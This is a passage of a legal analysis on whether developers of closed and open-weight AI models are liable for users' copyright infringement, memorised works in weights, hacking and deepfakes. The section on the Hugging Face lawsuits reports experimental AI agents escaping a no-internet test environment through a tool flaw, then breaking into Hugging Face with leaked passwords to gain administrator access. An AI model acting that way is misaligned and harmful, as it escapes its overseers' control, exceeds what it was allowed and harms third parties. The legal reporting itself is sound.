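The two developers in the example differ greatly in how much control they have. The closed developer can refuse the requests of the user who sells cartoon pictures, and its contract almost certainly lets it close his account. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have allowed it to suspend anyone whose use could harm others. Under *Napster*, the closed developer would have to use these powers as far as its system permits. It could search prompts for the character's name and compare finished pictures with known images of the character. A user who describes the character without naming it would be harder to catch, and the court would have to decide how much checking the system makes possible.

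Profit is easier to dispute. If the closed developer charges a flat subscription, it can rely on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning and argue that the user would have paid the same to draw landscapes. The studio would answer with *Fonovisa*, where every vendor also paid the same rent. The two decisions are compatible in that both courts asked whether infringement attracted paying customers. Infringement is more likely to attract customers to an image generator than to an internet connection, which people need for almost everything. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, users flooded social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Copyright does not protect a style, but the episode suggests that familiar-looking pictures can bring in customers.

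The studio would have to show that its own characters are part of what attracts subscribers. The Ninth Circuit held in 2017 that a plaintiff must connect the defendant's profit to infringement of the plaintiff's own works, not just to infringement in general. Disney may be able to show this with search data, customer surveys or the provider's internal messages. An illustrator whom few subscribers have heard of probably cannot, even if the model reproduces her pictures more faithfully.

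A business that reaches a closed model through an API usually pays for each picture, so the developer earns more every time someone generates the character. A court might still treat this like Cox's flat fee, because the developer earns the same from a lawful picture. But a per-picture fee is much closer to H. L. Green's share of record sales than a subscription is. Free accounts offer limited protection, because a provider that uses them to attract future subscribers resembles Napster.

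The open developer has no user accounts to close or prompts to read, and it collects no fee, so the studio would fail to prove either control or profit. The studio could argue that a popular release benefits the developer indirectly by attracting investment, recruits and customers for its other products. *Napster* gives that argument some support on profit, but the developer would still lack control.

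No court has yet had to decide whether a developer controls what people do with downloaded weights. The question nearly arose when authors sued Meta over its Llama models. They claimed that all of the models' output was an infringing adaptation of their books, and that Meta was vicariously liable because it could control that output. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim because the authors had not identified any output that copied their work. Vicarious liability requires direct infringement, so he did not need to consider control.

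### Licences, paid access and paid hosting

Some developers publish weights but keep a contractual power over them. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, reserves a right to restrict use of the model, and Meta's Llama licence ends if the user breaks its terms. *Grokster* suggests that such a clause is not enough by itself for vicarious liability. A developer that does not know who has its model and cannot switch off a copy has the right to supervise its use but not the ability.

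The case for vicarious liability is stronger when the licensee is a known business that pays. Suppose the open developer lets hobbyists use its image model for free but takes a percentage of revenue from a company whose app sells pictures. The developer can end that company's licence, which would probably make the company stop. This arrangement is close to that of the record counters in H. L. Green's stores. The developer could instead charge large users a fixed fee, which would weaken the case on profit, but it would still be able to end their licences.

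Other companies publish weights and also sell access to the same model on their own servers. A court would have to consider where the model was running for each infringement, because the company can stop its API customers but not people running the model at home. A studio that finds an infringing picture for sale may not know whether it came from the company's servers or a downloaded copy. The company's records could show which, as could a watermark added only to pictures made on its servers. Selling access should not make the company responsible for home users, even if the free download advertises the paid service, because it gives the company no more control over them.

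A host that only stores weights cannot control the copies people have already downloaded. If a host also rents out computers on which visitors run uploaded models, it has user accounts, can stop a particular model, and is paid for the time the model runs. If the most popular models on the paid service are add-ons that draw famous characters, the host begins to resemble Cherry Auction.

The DMCA safe harbour offers such a host limited help. Its condition about profit and control resembles the vicarious test, but courts interpret control more narrowly here, because every host can remove files and the safe harbour would otherwise protect nobody. In a 2012 case against YouTube, the appeals court in New York required more than the ability to remove files, such as substantial influence over what users do. An earlier California decision had found that a company had such influence because it screened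 the websites in its network and advised them on layout and content. A host that only ranks models by popularity does much less. Running the models probably falls outside the safe harbour, so the ordinary vicarious test would still apply to it.

### Whether the test discourages oversight

Critics of the vicarious test argue that it rewards developers for giving up oversight. A closed developer's contact with users lets it correct faults and block people who misuse the model, but also gives a plaintiff the evidence it needs to prove control. A developer that publishes its weights and has no further contact with users avoids most of the risk of a vicarious claim.

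The criticism is right about the direction of the incentive but probably overstates its strength. A company is liable only if infringement occurs and brings in money, so a closed developer that uses its filters well lowers its risk. It also has commercial reasons to keep control, above all subscription revenue. The rule is more likely to affect undecided developers, such as a university laboratory choosing between publishing its weights and running a small public service.

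One proposed replacement comes from product liability. The copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued in 2007 that *Sony* should not have borrowed its rule from patent law, because Congress had left secondary copyright liability to develop from general tort principles. They would ask whether the defendant had a reasonable alternative design that was feasible at the time and would have prevented enough harm to outweigh any loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the available changes to the Betamax would have hurt its users and done little for copyright owners. Judge Posner's cost test in *Aimster* was similar.

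Supporters of applying this test to AI would extend it from a model's design to the way a company runs it. A court could then ask whether the developer removed duplicate works from its training data, which makes a model less likely to memorise them, and whether it had people attack the model before release to find weaknesses. For a closed model, the court could also ask whether the developer used filters and closed the accounts of repeat infringers. It could treat a refusal to let outside researchers study the model as unreasonable if they might have found the fault. Congress could give some protection from vicarious claims to developers that take reasonable precautions, so that staying in contact with users would no longer count against them.

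For open weights, the difficult question is what counts as an alternative design. If a court compares one open release with another, the developer can satisfy the test with cleaner training data and better training against infringing requests. If the court also treats keeping the model on a server as an alternative design, the studio can argue that nearly every open release was unreasonable, because a server allows filters that users cannot remove. The developer would reply that a closed service is a different product, because users cannot run it privately or study the model's internals. The outcome would depend largely on how much the court values those uses, and a jury might see little value in them after the studio shows it a page of copied characters.

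Cost is a further objection. The largest AI companies can pay for testing, filters and expert witnesses, but a hobbyist who publishes an add-on cannot. Even a defendant with a good case has to pay lawyers to prove that its choices were reasonable, whereas the staple-article rule can end a case early. Developers would also struggle to know what the test required, since safeguards improve quickly and companies keep many of their methods secret. Some might avoid developing a new safeguard in case courts later expected everyone to use it.

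*Cox* makes it very difficult for courts to adopt the proposal, because leaving out a reasonable filter satisfies neither of the two grounds for contributory liability that the case recognizes. The proposal would therefore need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could define contributory liability in the Copyright Act, as it has done in patent law.

### Employers, agents and AI agents

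Outside copyright, vicarious liability depends on a relationship such as employment and does not require the wrong to be profitable. More broadly, a principal, someone who appoints another person to act on their behalf and under their control, can be liable for what that agent does. Customers are not their suppliers' agents. The user in the example acts for himself when he breaks into a company's network or makes a deepfake, so neither developer is vicariously liable for him. The closed developer's power to close his account does not make it vicariously liable, because the test of control and profit is a copyright test.

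The harder case is software that acts without detailed instructions. AI companies use the word "agent" for a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, but such a system is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, a company cannot avoid liability by blaming its software, but a plaintiff cannot treat the software as an employee and must show that the company itself did something wrong. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

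### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, without the filters it puts on its public products, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the plaintiff's account. The agents found a flaw in an internal tool and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents then used leaked passwords and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they gained administrator access in under 13 hours. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

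Hugging Face did not sue, but on 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. It sued under California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes that access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST attributes knowledge both to the agents and to OpenAI's staff, alleging that the staff either knew or were wilfully blind. If the agents are only instruments, the allegation about staff is safer, because the agents would have no knowledge that the law could attribute to OpenAI.

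LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. The law bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of its case. LASST faces a further difficulty because it was not the victim of the attack. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a loss of its own. LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the attack as its loss. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

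California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a stronger position because the state does not need to show a loss of that kind. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the public's rights) and for misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents the attack as a foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions, and cites the company's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI answered that the state had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

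LASST's lawyers also represent four advocacy groups in a broader case filed the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. No court had issued a reported ruling on the merits of any of the three suits by early December 2026.

### Whose agent a downloaded model is

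OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their task, so the Hugging Face suits do not raise the question of which company was responsible for the agents. With an open-weight model, different people may do each of these things. If someone downloads the model and sets it to work, it is that person's instrument. They choose its task, decide which systems it can reach and are the only ones who can stop it. If they ask it to test their own website and it breaks into someone else's, a California court would not let them argue that the model acted by itself.

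The open developer is not the principal, because it gave no instructions and had no control when the break-in happened. But the California law also applies to anyone who developed or modified the system, so the developer and any fine-tuner cannot use the same defense either. The victim would still need separate grounds to sue them, such as negligence in training or releasing the model.

Responsibility is less clear when the user rents an agent that runs on a closed developer's servers. The user sets the task, but the developer operates the model and can halt it, so a court could find that both were using it. Open developers face the same risk before they publish a model's weights. If an unreleased model escapes during testing on the developer's own computers, the developer's plan to give the weights away later does not change its liability.

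## When the weights themselves may be an infringing copy

The developer of an open-weight model can answer most claims about its users' infringement by showing that it neither encouraged nor controlled those users. That defense fails if the weights themselves contain a copy of a protected work, because the developer then infringed by publishing them, even if no user did anything wrong.

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to copy it and to distribute copies to the public. Someone who distributes an unauthorised copy is directly liable, even without knowing what the file contained. The staple-article rule would not help a developer whose released weights were such a copy, because it protects sellers of equipment that buyers misuse, and Sony's video recorders contained no copies of films. The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, but the model's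 many lawful uses and the developer's good intentions would not be defences in themselves.

A claim based on distributing weights affects only developers who release them. Closed developers still store their weights on servers, though, and storing an unauthorised copy can infringe the right to make copies. A German court has ruled against two closed services on that ground.

### Memorisation

Training mostly teaches a model general patterns, such as grammar or the usual shape of a detective story. Sometimes the model retains a particular text, picture or tune closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use "extraction" for getting the material back out. Nobody can find the material by opening the model file, because the information is spread across the weights.

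Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model contains copies of the works it has memorised. If a model can produce a long passage word for word, the passage must have been encoded in its weights, because there is nowhere else it could have come from. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. Weights stay the same once training ends, and software can turn them back into text. They do not claim that a model copies everything it trains on, since much of what it learns is general.

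*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues instead that a technical finding of memorization should not be treated as a legal finding. This objection is strongest where the evidence of memorization is thin. A model may complete a sentence correctly because the sentence is a cliché, and copyright does not protect facts or short stock phrases. The objection is much weaker where a model can recite a whole novel.

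### How much of a book a model holds

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation book by book, testing 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the collection of pirated books inside The Pile. Earlier research had mostly reported averages, which are of little use to an author who has to prove that a model copied a particular work.

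Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the one before, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

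p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks quickly unless every token has a probability close to 100 per cent. If each token's probability is 90 per cent, the whole passage's is only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

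Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. It had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely, and when the researchers gave it only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the book. It had memorised much less of lesser-known books. In the study's first published figures, it had memorised about 42 per cent of *Harry Potter* well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, compared with 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

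Repetition probably explains much of the difference. Passages from famous books also appear in reviews, quotations and fan sites, so the same words may appear many times in the training data. The theory that weights are copies therefore helps best-selling authors most. A typical author may be able to prove that a developer used her book for training but not that the model retained it. Cooper and colleagues add that these differences make class actions harder, because evidence that a model retained one book does little to show that it retained another.

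The 0.1 per cent threshold is a scientific standard, but a court might want to know how easily an ordinary user could obtain the text. The study also tested base models, which simply continue a text, rather than versions trained to answer questions. This is a fair test for open weights, because anyone can download a base model if the developer has published it.

Closed models memorise books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word, without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of a book after the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 per cent.

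### The position in the United States

In a report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that a model's weights can infringe if the model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. The Office saw a strong argument that copying such weights infringes the right to make copies, even when the person copying them had no part in the training. The report does not bind courts, but it supports a claim against anyone who republishes such a model.

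No US court has finally decided whether weights are an infringing copy. In 2023 Judge Chhabria dismissed the theory that Meta's Llama models were themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, calling it "nonsensical". In the *Andersen* suit, Judge Orrick allowed a similar theory to proceed because a copy can exist as a mathematical representation. Chhabria had no evidence of memorisation at that stage, and Orrick only had to decide whether the artists' allegations were plausible.

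Two rulings in June 2025 came closer to the issue, and both held that training a language model on books was fair use on the facts before them. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's survey *AI and copyright*, Judge William Alsup assumed in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the models had kept compressed copies of the books. The plaintiffs did not allege that users ever received infringing text, because Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria relied on a test in which Meta's own expert could not make any model produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books.

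Neither ruling protects an open developer whose model contains a whole novel. Alsup relied on filters, which a downloader can leave out, and Chhabria relied on Llama having barely memorised the books. Cooper and colleagues expect fair use to work differently for models whose developers share the weights with outsiders. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the AI company Ross Intelligence infringed by training a legal research service on Thomson Reuters' material. But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

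If an owner wins, the court can award up to $150,000 for each work that the defendant wilfully infringed. The award does not grow with the number of copies, so the developer of a model that contains three memorised novels could owe three awards, however many people download it. The owner can also ask the court to order infringing copies destroyed. A closed developer could comply by deleting the model and training a new one, but an open developer could not delete the copies that other people had downloaded.

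### Getty Images v. Stability AI in London

In British law, "secondary infringement" means dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing, selling or distributing them, or possessing them in the course of business. Unlike secondary liability, it makes the dealer liable for its own conduct, but only if the dealer knew or had reason to believe that the article was an infringing copy. British law therefore protects innocent distributors more than United States law does.

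The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model trained on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. It then relied on a rule that treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the rule covered Stable Diffusion because making the model had involved copying photographs, even if the finished model contained none of them.

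On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in the High Court. She accepted that an "article" could be intangible and, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, that a download could count as an import. But she held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and found that the weights contained learned patterns. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI* (2025) quotes her finding that they "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

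The decision depended partly on the evidence. According to Clifford Chance, the court noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorised any specific work. A British court could therefore follow Smith's reasoning and still find that Llama 3.1 70B is an infringing copy of *Harry Potter*.

Smith allowed Getty to appeal and, according to Tobitt (2025), thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case from 10 November 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Getty had withdrawn its claim that training in Britain infringes, so the appeal does not cover it.

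A win for Getty would go further than the memorisation theory, because any model whose training involved copying that British law forbids could be an infringing copy, whatever its weights had retained. The British exception for analysing text and data covers only non-commercial research. Open developers would face most of the risk, since each download in Britain brings the weights into the country, whereas a closed model can stay on a server abroad while British customers use it.

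### The Munich rulings against OpenAI and Suno

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court I ruled the other way. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word. The court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that storing them there was copying. It compared the models to compressed files that lose some detail. EU law allows companies to copy works to analyse text and data, but the court held that this exception does not cover works that remain in the finished model.

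The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in both the model and its answers, and to pay damages. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the order also barred OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in December 2025. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

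The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the American music generator Suno. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "Latino Pop", but no melody or rhythm. Suno produced recognisable versions of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The testers submitted each prompt between 4 and 176 times and chose the closest results. Suno argued that its weights were far too small to store its training data. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) considered this irrelevant, because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained these six songs.

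Suno does not publish its weights. The court found a copy in Germany because Suno kept the model on servers there to give German users faster responses. It also held that offering the model was itself a communication of the songs to the public, which copyright owners have the exclusive right to authorise. It was enough that users could retrieve the songs, whether or not any of them did. Suno can appeal.

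The court's reasoning would affect open developers more severely, although the case did not involve an open release. The court held that a model can contain a copy even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge and full access to the weights, and open release provides that access. Website filters would not change that. Suno could remove its model from Germany by moving its servers, though it might still be liable for songs it delivered to German users. An open developer could only block German downloads and hope that nobody republishes the weights.

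The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Smith had no evidence of a memorised photograph, while the Munich judges could compare the songs with Suno's output. The EU's highest court is considering related questions in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini chatbot's answers. In a non-binding opinion in autumn 2026, an adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

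### What developers, hosts and fine-tuners can do

An open developer can reduce the risk before it publishes a model. It knows what it trained on, so it can remove repeated texts and test the finished model on the books and songs the model is most likely to have memorised. Cooper and colleagues' method needs only one calculation per passage. But no developer can test every work in a large collection, and the Suno judgment rested on six songs out of millions of recordings. Testing also comes too late for models that are already public.

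The DMCA safe harbour should protect a US host that removes the weights after a valid notice. US courts also generally require a direct infringer to have chosen to make or send the copy, and a host whose system responds automatically to uploads and downloads can argue that it made no such choice. In the EU, Suno could not rely on a similar protection for hosts because the model and its output were its own content. A site that passively stores models uploaded by others fits that protection much better.

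Hosts would still struggle to judge whether a notice is right. They would have to test the model against the work, and a host that wants to keep its protection will probably remove the file before doing so. Removing the original would also leave online any altered versions that other users had uploaded, and each of those could contain the same work.

Fine-tuners who republish a whole model face the most legal risk relative to their resources. Suppose a hobbyist trains Llama 3.1 70B to write better Spanish and uploads the result. If the original weights contain *Harry Potter*, the new ones almost certainly do too, and the hobbyist has copied and distributed the novel. The hobbyist may not know this, since downloaders usually cannot see the training data, but in the United States not knowing would at most reduce the damages. The law firm Reed Smith points out that many closed providers promise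 to cover customers sued over the model's output, a protection that open-weight licences typically lack.

The fine-tuner can avoid much of this risk by publishing only a small file of changes and letting users download the original model from its developer. That file would not contain what the original had memorised, but it could still contain works from the fine-tuner's own training data. A file trained repeatedly on one author's novels is quite likely to memorise them.

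## Aiding and abetting outside copyright

The user in the running example also broke into a company's network and made a sexual deepfake, and copyright law covers neither wrong. To hold the developer responsible for these acts, a victim will usually have to argue that it aided and abetted the user. *Cox* is a decision about copyright law, so it does not limit such claims. But the Supreme Court has also taken a narrow view of aiding and abetting in cases about social media and guns.

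### The test

Courts take the modern test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, had shot and killed a doctor who surprised him during a burglary. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, had kept accounts and typed letters for his trade in stolen goods, though she never went to a burglary. The court held her liable for the death, because violence was a foreseeable result of the business she was helping. Parr (2024), in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, lists the court's three requirements:

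- Someone else commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
- The defendant is generally aware, while helping, of having a role in unlawful activity.
- The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrongful act.

To decide whether help is substantial, courts consider the kind of wrong, the amount of help and how long it lasted. They also consider whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind.

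Courts weigh knowledge and help together. If the help was slight, the plaintiff needs strong evidence of a guilty mind. If the help was direct and unusual, a court can more readily infer that the defendant meant to take part. A shopkeeper who sells a ladder to a stranger is not liable for the burglary that follows, but one who lends a ladder to a burglar after hearing which house he has chosen may well be. The shopkeeper must know of the plan while helping, not learn of it the next day. This timing matters for open-weight developers because most of their help ends when a user downloads the weights.

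### Twitter and the Istanbul attack

In January 2017 an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US anti-terrorism statute that expressly covers aiding and abetting. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money. The companies' software had recommended ISIS posts to interested users, and Google had allegedly shared YouTube advertising revenue with ISIS accounts.

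The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Nobody disputed the first two requirements, so the Court had to decide whether the companies had knowingly given substantial help. It held that they had given ISIS the same service, including recommendations, as everyone else. The relatives did not allege that the gunman had used any of the sites or say how much revenue Google had shared. As Parr explains, the companies' failure to remove ISIS accounts might have counted for more if the law had separately required them to do so.

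The relatives argued that helping ISIS in general was enough for liability, while the companies wanted to require a strict link between their help and the attack itself. The Court accepted neither position, so distant help can still lead to liability in an extreme case. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

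### Gun makers and Mexican cartels

Mexico sued seven American gun makers over weapons that traffickers had carried to its drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the makers had themselves broken gun laws. It argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. All nine justices found its allegations insufficient in the Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had made three kinds of allegation:

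- The makers supplied dealers they knew to be selling to traffickers. Mexico did not identify those dealers, and the makers sold only to wholesalers, so the Court saw no reason to think they knew which dealers were responsible. It also doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms could ever be enough.
- The makers failed to control their dealers, for example by banning bulk sales. The Court answered that a failure to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.
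- The makers designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartels, such as military-style rifles and a pistol called "El Jefe". Many law-abiding people buy the same guns. The makers had also not tried to produce serial numbers that criminals could not remove, but that did not show that they wanted the crimes to succeed.

Mexico's accusation covered a whole industry and unnamed offenders, so it needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" help.

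The Supreme Court contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in 1943. The pharmacy had sold a small-town doctor roughly 300 times as much morphine as an ordinary doctor used. It offered him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. Although morphine was a lawful product, the conviction stood because the pharmacy had actively encouraged one particular offender.

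### Cisco's surveillance system

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, faced allegations much closer to *Direct Sales* than to *Taamneh*. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, accused it of helping the Chinese government persecute them. They alleged that Cisco competed for a contract to design a national surveillance system and promised to tailor it to the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers then allegedly built tools that identified members from their internet activity, and kept upgrading the system from California. The plaintiffs said officials used the system to find, arrest and torture thousands of people.

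The Supreme Court ended *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026 without deciding whether the defendants' conduct amounted to aiding and abetting. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. Six justices held that courts may not create new kinds of claim under it. One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. That claim failed because the Act does not mention aiding and abetting. In a January 2026 order, the Court had already declined to review whether a helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose or need only know of it.

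*Cisco* makes it harder to sue helpers under federal statutes that do not mention them, but a developer who builds a model to a customer's unlawful specification could still be liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets victims sue "the violator" but does not mention people who aid the violator. If a user broke into a company's network with the model, the company would probably do better to sue the developer under state law.

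### Code that its author cannot take back

The closest software cases concern cryptocurrency. Uniswap is a system for trading digital tokens without a middleman. Its core programs run automatically on a blockchain, a shared public record, and nobody can change them once they are running. Anyone can create a token and offer it for trade. Investors who had bought fraudulent tokens did not know who had issued them, so in *Risley v. Universal Navigation* they sued the system's developer, known as Uniswap Labs, and its chief executive.

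Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York dismissed the investors' federal securities claims, and the appeals court agreed in February 2025. According to the National Law Review, the appeals court thought it illogical to hold the author of such a program liable under securities law for another person's misuse of it. The investors then claimed under state law that the company had aided and abetted the fraud. Failla dismissed the rest of the case on 2 March 2026, and the investors cannot bring those claims again. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) explains that she held that offering a neutral marketplace was not substantial assistance, even if many of the tokens on it were fraudulent. Complaints the company received after the losses, social media posts and an academic study of scam tokens did not show that it had known of these frauds in time.

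*Risley* helps closed developers as well as open ones, because the investors traded through a website that Uniswap Labs ran. The company therefore had more continuing contact with them than an open developer has with people who download its weights.

Tornado Cash is a harder case. It mixes many people's cryptocurrency deposits so outsiders cannot trace who paid whom, which protects ordinary users' privacy but also helps thieves. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, citing its use by North Korean hackers. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because programs that nobody can alter are not "property" under the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

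Prosecutors nevertheless pursued Roman Storm, one of the developers. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (S.D.N.Y. 2025) lists conspiracies to launder money, run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violate sanctions. In August 2025 the jury convicted him only of the money-transmitting conspiracy. The DeFi Education Fund, which supports him, notes that the conviction carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two counts, and prosecutors want to retry him on them. Judge Failla, who is also hearing this case, has postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, and in August 2026 she had still not decided whether to acquit him, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

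Besides the unalterable programs, prosecutors relied on the money that Storm and his partners expected to make and on their running the website through which most people used Tornado Cash. A developer that only publishes weights is in a better position than Storm, but one that also runs a paid service for the same model, knowing that particular criminals rely on it, is in a worse position. The conviction itself has little bearing on AI, because it depends on a licensing law for businesses that move money.

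A Dutch court was less sympathetic to the argument that the developers had lost control. In May 2024 it convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, of money laundering, and he appealed. The court reasoned that he and his partners had chosen to build a system they could not stop, and could have built in safeguards against abuse. That reasoning could extend to open weights, since the developer also chooses to give up control. But Tornado Cash existed to conceal where money came from, whereas a general model has no such single function.

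### The break-in and the deepfake

The open developer has a strong defence to both claims. It offered everyone the same file, did not know this user existed and gave him no help after the download. Its contribution to the break-in was more direct than Twitter's to the Istanbul attack, because the model found the weak points and wrote the code. But the developer knew only that some people would misuse the model, just as the gun makers knew that some dealers broke the law.

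The closed developer also offers one service to everyone, so it starts with the same defence. Its position gets worse if it learns what the user is doing. Suppose its software flags the account, an employee reads the conversation and sees an attack on a named company, and the developer leaves the account open because the user pays for its most expensive plan. The developer then knows of a specific wrong and continues to supply the means to commit it.

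This is doubtful as a basis for federal liability after *Smith & Wesson*, since the user gets only what any customer gets. State courts can go further. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking services can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a particular wrong. The complaint did not adequately allege that the bank knew this, but a closed developer's records might prove that it had such knowledge about a user. A flag that nobody read probably would not prove it, although a company that told its staff not to look would risk a finding of wilful blindness.

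A closed developer can recognise misuse more easily when the request is for a deepfake. If someone uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and asks for a naked version, the developer knows almost everything relevant except whether she consented. A request to find weaknesses in a network is more ambiguous, because companies hire people to do that.

### When an open developer would be liable

An open developer loses its defence if it publishes a model for the purpose of crime. Suppose someone fine-tunes a general model on scam emails and advertises it on a criminal forum as a way to empty pensioners' bank accounts. He can be liable without knowing any particular buyer or victim, because he has promoted the fraud and wants it to succeed. It does not matter that he charges nothing or cannot recall the copies. His victims would still have to show that the fraudsters used his model, which could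 be difficult if several were available. A security company that published a nearly identical model to teach employees to recognise scams would not have the same intent, and neither would the developer of the original model.

Helping a known criminal is just as legally risky for a developer. Suppose a man tells an engineer at the open developer that he runs fake investment sites and wants the model to stop warning his targets, and the engineer writes a training script for him. This resembles *Direct Sales*, because the engineer gives one known offender help that the public does not get. Even a short script could be enough for liability, since the engineer knows what it is for. If the engineer wrote it as part of the job, the company could be vicariously liable as the employer. An engineer who answered a stranger's general question about fine-tuning would not be liable, even if the stranger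 turned out to be a fraudster.

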